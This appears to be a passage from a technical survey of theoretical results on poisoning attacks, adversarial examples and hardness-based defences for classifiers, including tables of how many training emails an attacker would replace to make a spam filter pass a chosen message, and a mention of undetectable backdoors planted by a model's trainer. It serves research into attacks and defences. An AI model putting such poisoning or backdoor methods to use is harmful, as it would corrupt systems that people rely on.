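Let f(T) be 1 if training on the set T produces the bad outcome, and 0 otherwise. The target set S contains every training set with f(T) = 1, and ε is the probability that a random training set is in S. To test membership in S, the attacker trains a classifier on T and checks the result. Any attack that moves a random point into S is a poisoning attack, with m in place of n.

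Mahloujifar and Mahmoody apply this reduction to two bad outcomes:

- *An inaccurate classifier.* Here f(T) = 1 if the classifier's error rate reaches a threshold, such as 5%. The attack lowers the learner's confidence, which is its probability of producing a classifier better than the threshold. Since the attacker can only estimate error rates from random test examples, the theorem promises an error rate of at least 99% of the threshold, or 4.95%.
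- *An error on a chosen input.* Here f(T) = 1 if the classifier mislabels one particular input x, which the attacker picks before training.

For a chosen input, ε can differ greatly from the learner's average error rate. A learner with an average error of 1% might mislabel the same 1% of inputs after every training run and label the rest correctly. For each of the correctly labeled inputs, ε is zero, so an attacker has no probability of error to amplify.

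### Tampering at random positions

The first attacks of this kind needed to replace a constant fraction of the training set. They grew out of a 1985 noise model by Leslie Valiant, in which an adversary chooses each incoming example with independent probability p. Later impossibility proofs in this model relied on wrong labels. A p-tampering attacker also controls each example with independent probability p, but may only substitute correctly labelled examples that the distribution can produce. The 2020 survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* traces p-tampering to a 2014 security paper by Austrin and co-workers.

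Mahloujifar and Mahmoody turned p-tampering into an attack on learners in 2017, and Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017), in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, improved the bounds. Whenever their attacker may replace an example, it draws candidates and rejects each with a probability that rises as the candidate's partial expectation falls. For a deterministic learner and a yes-or-no outcome, this raises the probability of the bad outcome from ε to at least

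ε / (1 − p(1 − ε)),

apart from an error that the attacker can make as small as it likes. The gain is modest. With ε = 1% and control over a tenth of the examples, the guaranteed probability is 1.11%. To guarantee 50%, the attacker needs control over 99% of the examples.

No p-tampering attack can do much better in general, because the attacker can't choose which examples to replace. Suppose a fraud detector misses a rare type of fraud only if its training set contains no example of it. If training sets contain 4.6 such examples on average, about 1% contain none. An attacker who can choose positions can remove every such example with at most ten replacements in 99% of training sets. A p-tampering attacker can remove each one only with probability p, so the chance that none remain is ε^(1−p), where ε is the original 1%. That is 1.6% for p = 0.1, and it reaches 50% only at p = 0.85.

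The random positions also protect the learner's overall accuracy. Mahloujifar and colleagues consider learning problems where some available classifier is always right and the learner may output any classifier consistent with its data. After the attack, about (1 − p)m of the examples are still untampered random draws. A classifier that fits the whole tampered set also fits these, so the learner does about as well as it would with (1 − p)m untampered examples.

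This argument fails if the attacker can look at each example before deciding whether to replace it, because the remaining examples are then no longer a random sample. In the paper's counterexample, with p = 0.1, there are 20 equally likely inputs. Either all have the label 0, or the 20th has the label 1 and the others 0. The attacker replaces every copy of the 20th input with a copy of the 19th, which changes about 5% of the examples. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so it can only guess the 20th input's label, no matter how many examples it gets.

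### Budgets of order √m

In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar and colleagues applied Talagrand's inequality to training sets. They proved that an attacker with unlimited computing power can raise the probability of the bad outcome from ε to 1 − δ by replacing at most

√(m·ln(1/(εδ)))

examples. To make an inaccurate classifier certain, the attacker needs at most √(m·ln(1/ε)/2) replacements on average.

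Mahloujifar and Mahmoody then gave a polynomial-time attack with an average budget of (2/ε)·√(m·ln(2/δ)). As with evasion, this budget is a vanishing fraction of m only if ε is well above 1/√m. In 2019, Etesami and colleagues used MUCIO to remove this limit, obtaining a polynomial-time poisoning attack for every non-negligible ε with a budget of order √(m·ln(1/(εδ))).

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on 100,000 emails, and an attacker wants a particular message to get through. The table shows how many emails the attacker replaces under each result to raise the message's chance of getting through to 99%. The MUCIO figures use the constant 2 from its proof and assume exact partial expectations.

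| Result | Initial chance 10% | Initial chance 1% | Initial chance 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-tampering, average | 99,888 | 99,990 | 99,999 |
| Existence, 99% of training sets | 831 | 960 | 1,073 |
| Polynomial-time attack of 2018, average | 14,558 | 145,579 | 1.46 million |
| MUCIO, 99% of training sets | 1,662 | 1,919 | 2,146 |

If 1% of training runs initially produce a filter that lets the message through, MUCIO needs to replace at most 1.9% of the emails. The 2018 attack's guarantee is useless at that 1% rate because its bound on replacements exceeds the number of emails in the training set.

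With these numbers, MUCIO has to detect changes of about 1% in the message's chance of getting through. To estimate that chance, the attacker fills the rest of the training set with random emails, trains the filter, checks whether the message gets through, and repeats this many times.

These estimates are very hard to obtain in practice because every sample requires a complete training run. When the message's chance is 1%, measuring it to within a third of a percent of its value takes about ten million runs, and the attacker needs several such estimates for each of the 100,000 emails. The number of runs is polynomial in m, but nobody could train a large neural network that many times.

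### What the attacker sees and what the learner hides

Both polynomial-time attacks are online, so an attacker can poison data as it arrives. The existence result describes an offline attacker, who sees the whole training set before choosing what to replace.

All of these attacks use only correct labels. An auditor who inspected the poisoned emails one at a time would find real emails, each correctly marked as spam or not spam. The training set as a whole might still look unusual, for instance if it lacked one type of email.

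The theorems assume a deterministic learner, since f(T) must depend on the training set alone. Neural network training usually starts from random weights and processes the data in random order. An attacker who knows these random choices in advance can treat the training procedure as deterministic.

For other cases, Mahloujifar and colleagues suggest defining the bad outcome as a property of the training data. For example, the attacker could aim for training sets on which the learner mislabels x in at least half of its runs. But if a learner mislabels x with probability 1% whatever its training set, replacing examples has no effect.

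### Why robust statistics doesn't contradict the attacks

In 2016, Diakonikolas et al. and, separately, Lai et al. published polynomial-time methods for learning from data that an adversary has partly corrupted. Their error depends on the corrupted fraction but not on the dimension. This seems to conflict with an attack that defeats every deterministic learner by replacing 2% of its data.

Etesami and colleagues answer that the two results bound different quantities. The defences limit the size of an error, or how inaccurate a method's estimates of a distribution's parameters can be, while the attacks raise the probability of an outcome that could happen without them.

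A learner that estimates a coin's probability of heads from 100,000 tosses shows how both can hold. If the coin is fair, the estimate exceeds 0.5037 about 1% of the time. An attacker can raise that chance to 99% by changing about 736 tails to heads, which moves the estimate by only 0.0074. This attack doesn't violate the guarantee of a defence that keeps the error below 0.02 when an adversary corrupts 1% of the tosses.

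The same holds for a chosen input. A bound on a spam filter's overall error rate doesn't protect any particular message, because a filter with a 1% error rate over all emails can still let the attacker's message through.

A learner can resist these attacks if it almost never fails without them. In the problem with 20 inputs, the learner fails only if the 20th input is missing from its training set, which happens by chance with probability ε = 0.95^m. Since ln(1/ε) is proportional to m, so is the budget √(m·ln(1/(εδ))). This agrees with a direct count of the examples the attacker has to replace, which is about 5% of the training set.

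### Several parties training one model

Organisations such as hospitals sometimes train a shared model by exchanging messages based on their own data. *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (2018) studies an adversary who controls k of the parties. The distribution of each message a corrupted party sends can differ from the honest distribution by at most p.

The following attack stays within the limit. When a corrupted party is about to send a message, the adversary replaces the message with probability p and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The replacement is a random draw from the message's distribution in runs with the bad outcome.

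To see the effect, let Rᵢ be the factor by which message i multiplies the partial expectation. The replacement distribution makes a message Rᵢ times as likely as the honest one does, so the mixture makes it 1 − p + pRᵢ times as likely. This is at least Rᵢ^p, by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. In a run that ends badly, the partial expectation rises from ε to 1, so the factors Rᵢ multiply to 1/ε. If the adversary picks its k parties at random, each message comes from a corrupted party with probability k/N. Averaging over the choice of parties, by Jensen's inequality, shows that such a run becomes at least (1/ε)^(pk/N) times as likely. For some choice of k parties, the probability of the bad outcome is therefore at least

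ε^(1 − pk/N).

An adversary with full control (p = 1) of three out of ten hospitals can raise the chance of a bad model from 10% to 20%. If the adversary controls every party, the bound becomes ε^(1−p), which improves on the earlier p-tampering guarantee and matches the fraud-detector example.

Using randomness to combine the parties' contributions causes the same difficulty as a randomised learner. *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* allows the parties to include random values in their messages, so that the adversary can take those values into account. The attack also works if the randomness comes from a public beacon, a service that publishes random numbers, provided that the adversary can obtain the numbers.

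### Coin tossing with dependent messages

The polynomial-time attacks also apply to coin tossing, the problem that inspired them. In the protocols considered here, n parties each send one message in turn, and the messages together determine a bit. A message may depend on earlier ones, so the messages form a random process and need not follow a product distribution.

The proofs still work because they only require each new message to have the correct distribution given the messages before it, including any that the adversary has replaced. Honest parties ensure this by responding to the messages they receive. Suppose the first party sends a random bit and every other party copies it. If the adversary changes the first message from 0 to 1, all the later parties send 1. Changing one pixel of a finished photograph doesn't change the others, so the result for random processes doesn't extend to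 photographs.

Goldwasser, Kalai and Park (2015), in *Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited*, introduced the strong adaptive adversary, who reads a party's message before deciding whether to corrupt that party and change or block the message. They proved that no one-round protocol, however long its messages, withstands more than √n such corruptions, up to logarithmic factors. Their attack takes exponential time, but Mahloujifar and Mahmoody gave a polynomial-time attack that also covers protocols with up to n rounds. If the adversary's preferred bit has a constant probability, O(√n) corruptions raise that probability to 99%. MUCIO extends this to a bit that initially has any non-negligible probability.

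In a majority vote among 10,000 parties who send fair bits, a strong adversary needs about 116 corruptions for a 99% chance of success. An adversary who must decide whether to corrupt each bit before seeing it needs twice as many. MUCIO's general guarantee for any fair-coin protocol of this size is 460 corruptions. Etesami and colleagues note that when every message is a single bit, a modified version of their attack doesn't need to see the message first.

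An efficient adversary must be able to simulate the rest of the protocol. This is easy in a public-coin protocol, where parties broadcast fresh random bits and keep no secrets. If messages depend on secret values, the adversary may have no efficient way to sample later messages. Haitner and Karidi-Heller therefore describe the 2019 attack as efficient for protocols with certain properties, such as public coins. Their theorem covers parties that speak many times.

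The paper also reviews earlier work on two possible ways to get past the √n limit. Dodis proved that repeating a protocol several times and applying a fixed rule to the outcomes doesn't help. Making the adversary choose which parties to corrupt before the protocol starts could help more. In that setting, the corresponding theorem of Kahn, Kalai and Linial for single-bit messages rules out resistance only to about n/log n corruptions, far more than √n.

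An adversary has less freedom when the randomness comes from a blockchain. Bentov, Gabizon and Zuckerman studied attempts to extract a fair bit from Bitcoin's blockchain when an adversary controls a fraction p of the computing power. The adversary can discard a block it has produced so that a new one replaces it, but it can't choose the new block's contents. They showed that such an adversary can shift the probability of an outcome of the bit by p/12. Mahloujifar and colleagues call this kind of attack p-resetting, and their general bound gives a shift of p/(4 + 2p). With a quarter of the computing power, the adversary can raise the probability of its preferred outcome from 50% to nearly 56%, compared with 52% under the earlier bound.

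In 2021, Etesami, Gao, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody studied attacks with any number of corruptions, including far fewer than √n. In a majority vote among n parties, changing k zeros to ones raises the probability of a 1 by about 0.8k/√n when k is small, so no attack can guarantee a larger gain against every protocol. With 10,000 parties, for example, changing ten zeros to ones raises this probability from 50% to about 58%.

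## What the attacks require, and when hardness can still protect a classifier

MUCIO finds an error near almost every input in polynomial time, with a budget of order √n, if four conditions hold:

- The coordinates are independent, or efficient maps connect the distribution to one with independent coordinates.
- The classifier's error rate is non-negligible.
- The attacker can draw fresh inputs from the distribution.
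- The attacker can find out whether the classifier mislabels any given input.

If a condition fails, a classifier may have errors near almost every input that no efficient attacker can find.

### Errors too rare to find

Suppose inputs are strings of 10,000 random bits, and a classifier is wrong only when the first 100 bits match a secret password. An attacker who knows the password can turn any input into an error with at most 100 flips, and about 50 on average. But the error rate is 2^(−100), so a black-box attacker has to guess the password. Reading the classifier's code may not help either, because the code can check for the password using a cryptographic hash, from which the attacker can't feasibly recover it.

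Hardness can therefore protect a classifier even on a product distribution, if its errors are rare enough. Few classifiers have errors this rare, because learning from examples usually leaves an error rate high enough for MUCIO to work.

### Independence and the sampler

The sampler is a mild requirement when the coordinates are independent, because an attacker can build new inputs from old ones by taking each coordinate from a different input.

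If the coordinates are dependent, the attacker would have to complete a partly fixed input plausibly, such as by filling in the lower half of a photograph given the upper half. A good generative model might do this, but the actual lower half might still not fit the altered upper half, and the partial expectation would then be a poor guide.

The attacks still work under some kinds of dependence. The Gaussian attacks also work on the sphere, for example. They would work on images too if a generator produced the images from independent Gaussian numbers, could be inverted efficiently, and moved each image by at most L times the distance its latent input moved. An attacker could then compute an image's latent input, run the 2025 Gaussian attack on it, and apply the generator to the result. At an error rate of 1%, the image would move by at most about 3L on average.

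Nobody has shown that photographs come from such a generator with a small L. Etesami and colleagues state that their attacks do not rule out robust classifiers for images or voice.

### Who can query the true label?

The last condition is the hardest to meet in practice. If a program could return the true label of every image, the defender would use it as the classifier. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) points out that the true labels can be infeasible to compute even when labelled examples are easy to generate. Human labellers could not replace such a program, because even a coarse version of MUCIO needs around 20 billion queries for one 10,000-bit input.

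The attacker can't always do without the true labels. For example, suppose the true label is "yes" for a pseudorandom 1% of 10,000-bit strings, selected using a secret key so that they look random to anyone without it. A classifier that always answers "no" has an error rate of 1%. Of the 10,000 strings one bit flip away from a typical input, it misclassifies about 100. An attacker who can query the true labels finds one of these after about 100 attempts. Without those queries, the attacker can't recognise an error, and any nearby string it chooses is misclassified only about 1% of the time.

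Mahloujifar and Mahmoody reply that the attacker can instead try to change the classifier's prediction, which requires querying only the classifier. This works if the classifier gives some other answer with non-negligible probability, which a classifier that always answers "no" does not.

Under this reply, the new answer may be correct. That matters on a concentrated distribution, where the true label is also easy to change. If 10% of inputs truly belong to a class, almost every input can be changed into a member of that class within the attack's budget, and even a perfect classifier has to change its answer when that happens.

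Suppose, for example, that a classifier of Gaussian inputs answers "yes" half the time and has an error rate of 1%. The 2025 attack by Beigi and colleagues can turn a random input into a random input that the classifier labels "yes". At most 2% of the inputs labelled "yes" are mislabelled. Even if all these errors came from inputs that the classifier first labelled "no", the new answer would be correct for at least 96% of those inputs. A prediction-change attack therefore shows that the classifier's answers are unstable, but it shows that they are wrong only under the extra assumption that the true label stays the same.

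### Learners that take many queries to attack

Attacking some learners takes many queries, even with unlimited computing power. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) considers an attacker that knows the input distribution, the true labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training set. The attacker asks the trained classifier a limited number of yes-or-no questions. It then loses access and must commit to a rule that assigns a perturbation to every input. The query complexity is the smallest number of questions that lets the attacker achieve, for 99% of training sets, at least half the adversarial risk that an attacker with full knowledge could achieve.

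Their lower bounds come from a counting argument. With q yes-or-no answers, the attacker can choose among at most 2^q rules. If each rule works for at most a fraction β of training sets, all of them together work for at most 2^q·β. Success on 99% of training sets therefore requires

q ≥ log₂(0.99/β).

A learner is hard to attack in this sense if the location of its errors varies greatly from one training set to another.

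The nearest-neighbour rule, which gives an input the label of the closest training example, has this property. Głuch and Urbanke study the rule on a task in the plane where the two classes are parallel line segments. The attacker needs a number of queries proportional to m, the number of training examples, to come within a certain constant factor of the full-knowledge risk. The decision boundary at each place depends only on nearby examples, so a query there reveals almost nothing about the boundary elsewhere. A linear classifier on the same task has a straight boundary, which two binary searches can locate regardless of the number of training examples.

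The quadratic networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained on concentric spheres probably fall in between. Their decision boundary is an ellipsoid with about n² parameters, so Głuch and Urbanke expect about n² queries to be enough for an attack. They also argue that an attack needs at least about n queries, but they prove this only for a simplified error region, a single spherical cap pointing in a random direction.

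They also proved that, for many learners, the query complexity rises as the error rate ε falls. The lower bound is log₂(η/(3Cε)), where η is the full-knowledge adversarial risk and C limits how much more often the learner errs at any one point than on average. This bound grows very slowly. For a quadratic network in 500 dimensions, they cite an estimated error rate of 10^(−20) and an adversarial risk of 1/2, which gives a bound of only 64 queries when C = 1.

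These results are consistent with the polynomial-time attacks, because a requirement of m or n queries is polynomial and MUCIO makes far more. MUCIO can also query the classifier again for every new input, while the attacker in this model must fix a rule in advance. Głuch and Urbanke hope for a defence that would force an attacker to make exponentially many queries. But on a product distribution under Hamming distance, no classifier with a non-negligible error rate can force this on an attacker who can keep querying it and knows the true labels.

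### Hard in the worst case

Results on NP-hardness are also compatible with the attacks. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network changes its answer within a given distance of a given input. Assuming P ≠ NP, this rules out only a polynomial-time algorithm that decides the question for every network and input.

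The proof builds networks that compute logical formulas, so finding an adversarial example means finding values that make a formula true. This is hard only when such values are rare, because random guessing would soon succeed if a non-negligible fraction of all assignments worked. The hard networks therefore have target sets too small for MUCIO. The NP-complete problem also requires an exact answer in every case, whereas MUCIO may fail on a fraction δ of inputs and may make on the order of √n changes even when one change would cause an error.

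Worst-case hardness gave little protection to the networks that Marro and Lombardi tested. They combined seven standard attacks against small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compared the results with the exact distances to the nearest adversarial examples. On average, the best attack overestimated the distance by 2% to 5%.

They also proved that finding parameters that make a network robust, even around one input, belongs to a class of problems that complexity theorists believe to be harder still. But when a defence tests each input by attacking it, defeating an exact version of the defence is harder than running it, which is itself NP-hard.

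### Signed inputs

Garg and colleagues, including Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, used digital signatures to construct a classification problem in which hardness protects the classifier. A signer signs messages with a private key, and anyone can check the signatures with a matching verification key. If the scheme is secure, no efficient algorithm can sign a new message without the private key.

The construction starts from any problem and any classifier h that has error rate ε and can be fooled by small changes. Each input of the new problem has three parts: an original input x, a signature on x, and the verification key. If the signature is valid, the new classifier returns h(x). Otherwise, it returns a special symbol that means "tampered".

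An attacker succeeds by altering the input, within the budget, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. If the classifier returns the symbol instead, it has detected the attack and the attacker fails. Returning the symbol for an unaltered input counts as an error.

Every input has its own pair of keys. If the whole problem used a single secret key, only someone holding that key could generate examples, and the learner would need to get the verification key separately. But with individual keys, an attacker could create its own pair, insert its verification key into the input and sign anything.

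To prevent this, Garg and colleagues encode the verification key with an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy to recover the key after a constant fraction of the encoded bits have changed. The encoded key is n bits long and the other two parts are short by comparison, so an attacker has to change a constant fraction of the whole input to replace the key.

An attacker with a smaller budget cannot replace the original key. If it leaves x unchanged, the classifier either returns h(x) or detects the tampering. If it changes x, it needs a valid signature on the new x, and producing one would break the signature scheme. A polynomial-time attacker therefore succeeds with probability at most the original error rate ε plus a negligible amount.

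An attacker with unlimited computing power can change x exactly as it would against h and then try every possible signature. Suppose a signature has (log₂ n)² bits. With n = 10,000, this is 177 bits, so there are about 10^53 candidates to try, but writing the right one into the input takes at most 177 changes. If b changes fool h, then b + 177 changes fool the new classifier. (Signatures this short require a stronger cryptographic assumption than ordinary ones.)

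The construction violates the independence condition because the signature depends on x. When the attacker changes x, the old signature is no longer valid. With independent coordinates, changing part of an input never invalidates the rest. Anyone can still draw examples, the error rate can be as high as 1%, and the attacker can query the classifier and is given the true label of its input.

The version of MUCIO that breaks coin-tossing protocols doesn't help here, because it would need an honest signer to sign the altered input. Mapping the inputs back to the independent random bits that generated them doesn't help either, because this would require computing the private key from the verification key.

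### A classifier that must always answer

Some classifiers, such as one that reads traffic signs for a moving car, must always give a label. Garg and colleagues give another construction for this case, with the labels "yes" and "no". Each input contains n copies of a signature, which is valid if the correct label is "yes" and invalid if it is "no". The classifier answers "yes" if at least one copy is valid. Error-correcting codes protect the signed message and the key.

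An attacker has to spoil all n copies to turn a "yes" into a "no". Turning a "no" into a "yes" takes only one valid signature, which an attacker with unlimited computation can find by trying every possible signature. The classifier makes no errors without an attack and almost none against a polynomial-time attacker, but an unlimited attacker can make it fail on half of all inputs.

This construction is more artificial because the label depends only on whether the signature is valid, and the construction can't protect a classifier for an existing problem. It also relies on the corrupted-input definition of success, which compares the classifier's answer with the label of the original input. Under the error-region definition, one could argue that an input with a valid signature has become a true "yes".

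Neither construction rules out a different classifier that would resist even unlimited attackers. Garg and colleagues address this by applying the signature method to problems for which no polynomial-time learner can find a robust classifier. Bubeck and colleagues, and separately Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan, had constructed such problems under cryptographic assumptions. In the resulting problem, an unlimited attacker can defeat every classifier that a polynomial-time learner finds, but at least one classifier withstands all polynomial-time attackers.

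### Some hardness is necessary

Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose the examples are easy to generate, and an efficient learner produces classifiers that computationally unlimited attackers fool noticeably more often than polynomial-time attackers do. Then some problems in NP are hard on average, not just in the worst case.

The proof expresses attacks as logical formulas. One trains a classifier h, draws a new input x with label y, and writes a formula for the statement "x′ is within the budget of x, and h(x′) differs from y". Any values that make the formula true describe a successful attack. If attackers with unlimited computation succeed 50% of the time and efficient ones at most 10%, then half of these formulas have a solution, but no efficient algorithm solves more than 10% of them. Combining many formulas widens the gap until almost every combined formula has a solution,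 but efficient algorithms almost never find one.

So a defence based on hardness needs an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP. Garg and colleagues leave open whether such a defence would also provide cryptographic tools such as one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

### Hardness on the attacker's side

More recent work has examined how hardness can help an attacker. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, drop the perturbation budget. Their attacker may submit any inputs, however far from the originals, but the defender may flag suspicious ones. They proved that every learnable classification task has at least one of the following:

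- an attack that fools every defender with less than roughly the square root of the attacker's computing resources, and that such defenders can't tell from natural inputs;
- a defence that withstands every attacker with less than roughly the square root of the defender's resources.

In one example, each natural input contains a public key, the input's label in plain view and an encrypted copy of that label. A learner can classify these inputs by reading the visible label. The attacker replaces the visible label with a random bit, but the encrypted copy still determines the true label. Defenders who can't break the encryption can't tell whether the two labels match and can only guess the true one.

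In a related result, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed that whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient user can detect, and can then control the classifier's answers with tiny changes to its inputs. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) recounts this result but deals with the learner's difficulties. One of its questions is whether every robust classifier has a close approximation that is both robust and easy to compute.

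These results don't change the 2019 boundary between the attacks and the signature construction. Computational hardness can't protect a classifier with a non-negligible error rate on any product distribution under Hamming distance, or on several other distributions that efficient maps connect to a product distribution. It can protect classifiers for some problems with dependent coordinates, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

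Photographs fall into neither group, because their pixels are too dependent on one another for the attacks and they don't carry signatures. A camera could sign its photographs to expose later tampering with the files, but it would also sign a photograph of a stop sign that an attacker had covered with stickers. Garg and colleagues leave open whether hardness can protect image classifiers in some other way. Concentration makes such a defence necessary only if real images are concentrated enough that most photographs lie close to an error.

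## 2019: the first method for measuring concentration on image data

There is no known formula for the distribution of photographs, so researchers have to estimate its concentration from samples. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gave the first general method for doing this and tested it on four image datasets. On CIFAR-10, the method found a region that contains about 6% of the images and whose neighbourhood contains only 18%. A neighbourhood of the same radius around the errors of a leading robust network contained more than half. Concentration alone therefore could not explain why that network was so fragile.

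### Searching for a set instead of a point

MUCIO receives a random input and a fixed set S, and looks for a member of S close to the input. Measuring concentration requires a search over sets. Among all sets E of probability at least ε, the task is to find the one whose r-neighbourhood is smallest:

minimise P(E_r) subject to P(E) ≥ ε.

The minimum is the concentration function h(ε, r). As in the 2018 existence theorems, it is a lower bound on the adversarial risk of every classifier with an error rate of at least ε. The robust accuracy of such a classifier (the share of inputs with no error within distance r) is therefore at most 1 − h(ε, r). Mahloujifar and colleagues call this limit the intrinsic robustness.

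MUCIO doesn't solve this problem, because it gives no hint of which set is hardest to reach.

On a finite sample, the search over sets becomes a graph problem. Two sample points are linked if they are within distance r of each other, and the task is to choose a fraction ε of the points so that the chosen points and their neighbours are as few as possible. *Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs* (2026) describes a variant of this problem, vertex expansion, as NP-hard in general. The known efficient algorithms can return a set whose expansion exceeds the minimum by a factor that grows slowly with the size of the graph. Graphs built from images may be easier than the worst case, but for a statistical reason, solving the problem on the sample would still not give the right answer.

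### Why sample frequencies mislead

The obvious approach, replacing each probability with its frequency in the sample and picking the best set, fails badly in high dimensions.

Suppose we have 60,000 random points from the standard Gaussian distribution in 784 dimensions and want to estimate h(0.01, 4.65) under Euclidean distance. The true value is 99%. Let E be any 600 of the sample points, which make up the required 1% of the sample. Two random points are about 40 apart, so no other sample point lies within 4.65 of E, and the neighbourhood of E also contains 1% of the sample. The estimate is therefore 1%, the lowest possible value, even though the distribution is highly concentrated.

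The mistake is that E has a true probability of zero, because a fresh random point will never coincide with one of the 600. E therefore doesn't satisfy P(E) ≥ ε. Replacing the points with tiny balls doesn't help, since their total probability is still almost zero.

### Families of limited complexity

The remedy is to search only a family G of sets simple enough that their frequencies in the sample match their true probabilities. The same must hold for their r-neighbourhoods. Let h_G be the smallest neighbourhood probability over sets in G, and let ĥ_G be the same minimum computed from sample frequencies. If every frequency is within η of the true probability, then

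h_G(ε − η, r) − η ≤ ĥ_G(ε, r) ≤ h_G(ε + η, r) + η.

The left-hand inequality follows from considering the set that is best on the sample. Its true probability is at least ε − η, and its neighbourhood's true probability exceeds that neighbourhood's sample frequency by at most η. The right-hand inequality follows from considering the set that is best under the true distribution among those of probability at least ε + η. This set contains at least a fraction ε of the sample, so it is eligible for the search, and its neighbourhood's sample frequency exceeds the true probability by at most η.

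Whether all the frequencies are accurate at once depends on the family's complexity. A standard measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that sets in the family can split in every possible way. The neighbourhoods need their own complexity bound, because simple sets can have complicated neighbourhoods. Mahloujifar and colleagues could not use sets defined by neural networks because bounds exist for those sets but not for their neighbourhoods.

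They chose a different family for each distance:

- *For ℓ∞:* everything outside a union of T boxes, where a box limits each coordinate to an interval.
- *For ℓ2, the Euclidean distance:* a union of T balls.

Each family suits its distance because expanding a ball by r gives a larger ball, and expanding the outside of a box by r gives the outside of a smaller box.

Since G leaves out most sets, h_G can be larger than h. The convergence theorem therefore lets the family grow with the sample. If the distribution is well behaved, h doesn't jump at ε, and the sample contains at least T⁴ points, then ĥ_G converges to h(ε, r) with probability 1 as T increases. The proof sets the tolerance η to 1/T, and the probabilities that the estimation error exceeds η at each stage have a finite sum. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the error then exceeds the tolerance only finitely many times. As the number of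 boxes or balls grows, they can also approximate the best set more closely.

The theorem doesn't say how close an estimate is at any particular sample size, and the bound behind it is very loose. For T boxes in n dimensions, the published bound on the chance that some frequency is off by η or more is

8·exp(nT·ln T·ln m − mη²/128).

With 784 pixels, ten boxes and η = 0.01, this falls below 1 only when m exceeds about 600 billion images, but MNIST has 60,000 training images. The largest CIFAR-10 experiment used 75 boxes, for which the T⁴ rule would require about 32 million images, far more than the 50,000 available.

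### How the searches work

Finding the best set in either family is still a hard combinatorial problem, so Mahloujifar and colleagues used heuristics. Images of the same kind tend to form dense clusters. An error region that cuts into a cluster will cover much of it after a small expansion, so a good region should stay at least r away from the clusters.

The ℓ∞ search applies this idea as follows:

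1. For each training image, compute the ℓ1 distance to its 50th nearest neighbour. A short distance means that the image is in a dense area.
2. Take the densest fraction q of the images and divide them into T clusters with k-means, a standard method that assigns each point to the nearest of T centres and then moves the centres.
3. Cover each cluster with the smallest box that has the same centre.
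4. Enlarge every box by r on each side. The error region is everything outside the enlarged boxes.
5. Count the images outside the original boxes. This gives the size of the region's neighbourhood.
6. Raise q if the error region contains at least a fraction ε of the training images, and lower it otherwise. Repeat until q is known to within 0.005.

The count in step 5 can be too high when enlarged boxes overlap, but never too low, because every point in an original box is surrounded by its enlarged box. For CIFAR-10 with 40 boxes, the computation took a little over three hours on a server with 32 processors.

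The ℓ2 search places its balls one at a time. At each step, it tries every training image as a centre, with a range of radii, and keeps the ball that captures the fewest additional images when expanded by r. Its running time grows with the square of the number of images.

### Ten points in the plane

As a small example of the ℓ∞ search, let ε be 20% and r be 2, and allow two boxes. Seven of ten sample points form two tight groups, one at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the other at (10, 0), (11, 0) and (10, 1). The remaining points are A = (2.5, 2.5), B = (5, 5) and C = (6, 10). With so few points, we measure density by the distance to the nearest neighbour instead of the 50th. The seven grouped points are the densest, followed by A, B and C.

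| Points the boxes must cover | Outside the enlarged boxes | Outside the original boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 densest | B and C (20%) | A, B and C (30%) |
| 8 densest | B and C (20%) | B and C (20%) |
| 9 densest | C only (10%) | C only (10%) |

With seven points, the box around the left group ends at 1 and its enlarged version at 3. A lies between them, so it is in the neighbourhood but not in the region. Covering A too moves these edges to 2.5 and 4.5, and B is still outside both boxes. If the boxes must also cover B, only C remains in the region, and 10% is too little. The search therefore selects eight points and a region that doesn't grow on this sample.

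That result is probably too good, because the boxes were fitted to these ten points. A fair estimate requires new points. If three of ten new points fall outside the enlarged boxes and four fall outside the original ones, the estimates are 30% for the region and 40% for its neighbourhood. This test would not work if the region were only the two points B and C, since no new point would land on them.

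### The results of 2019

Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, Mahloujifar and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street). They set ε near the error rates of the best classifiers at the time. They fitted the regions to training images and measured them on separate test images. The table gives the test results, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

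| Images and assumed error ε | Distance | Radii r | Share in the region | Share in its neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1% | ℓ∞ | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.1–1.2% | 3.6%, 5.9%, 7.2%, 9.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 5% | ℓ∞ | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 5.9–6.1% | 11.6%, 14.8%, 18.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | ℓ∞ | 2/255, 4/255, 8/255, 16/255 | 5.3–6.1% | 8.1%, 13.7%, 18.1%, 28.8% |
| SVHN, 5% | ℓ∞ | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 8.6–8.9% | 10.2%, 12.5%, 13.8% |
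| MNIST, 1% | ℓ2 | 1.58, 3.16, 4.74 | 1.0–1.1% | 2.2%, 4.2%, 10.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 5% | ℓ2 | 1.58, 3.16, 4.74 | 5.0–5.2% | 7.8%, 16.2%, 20.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | ℓ2 | 0.25, 0.49, 0.98 | 5.1–5.2% | 5.5%, 5.8%, 6.6% |
| SVHN, 5% | ℓ2 | 0.31, 0.63, 0.94 | 6.9–7.6% | 7.3%, 8.2%, 8.9% |

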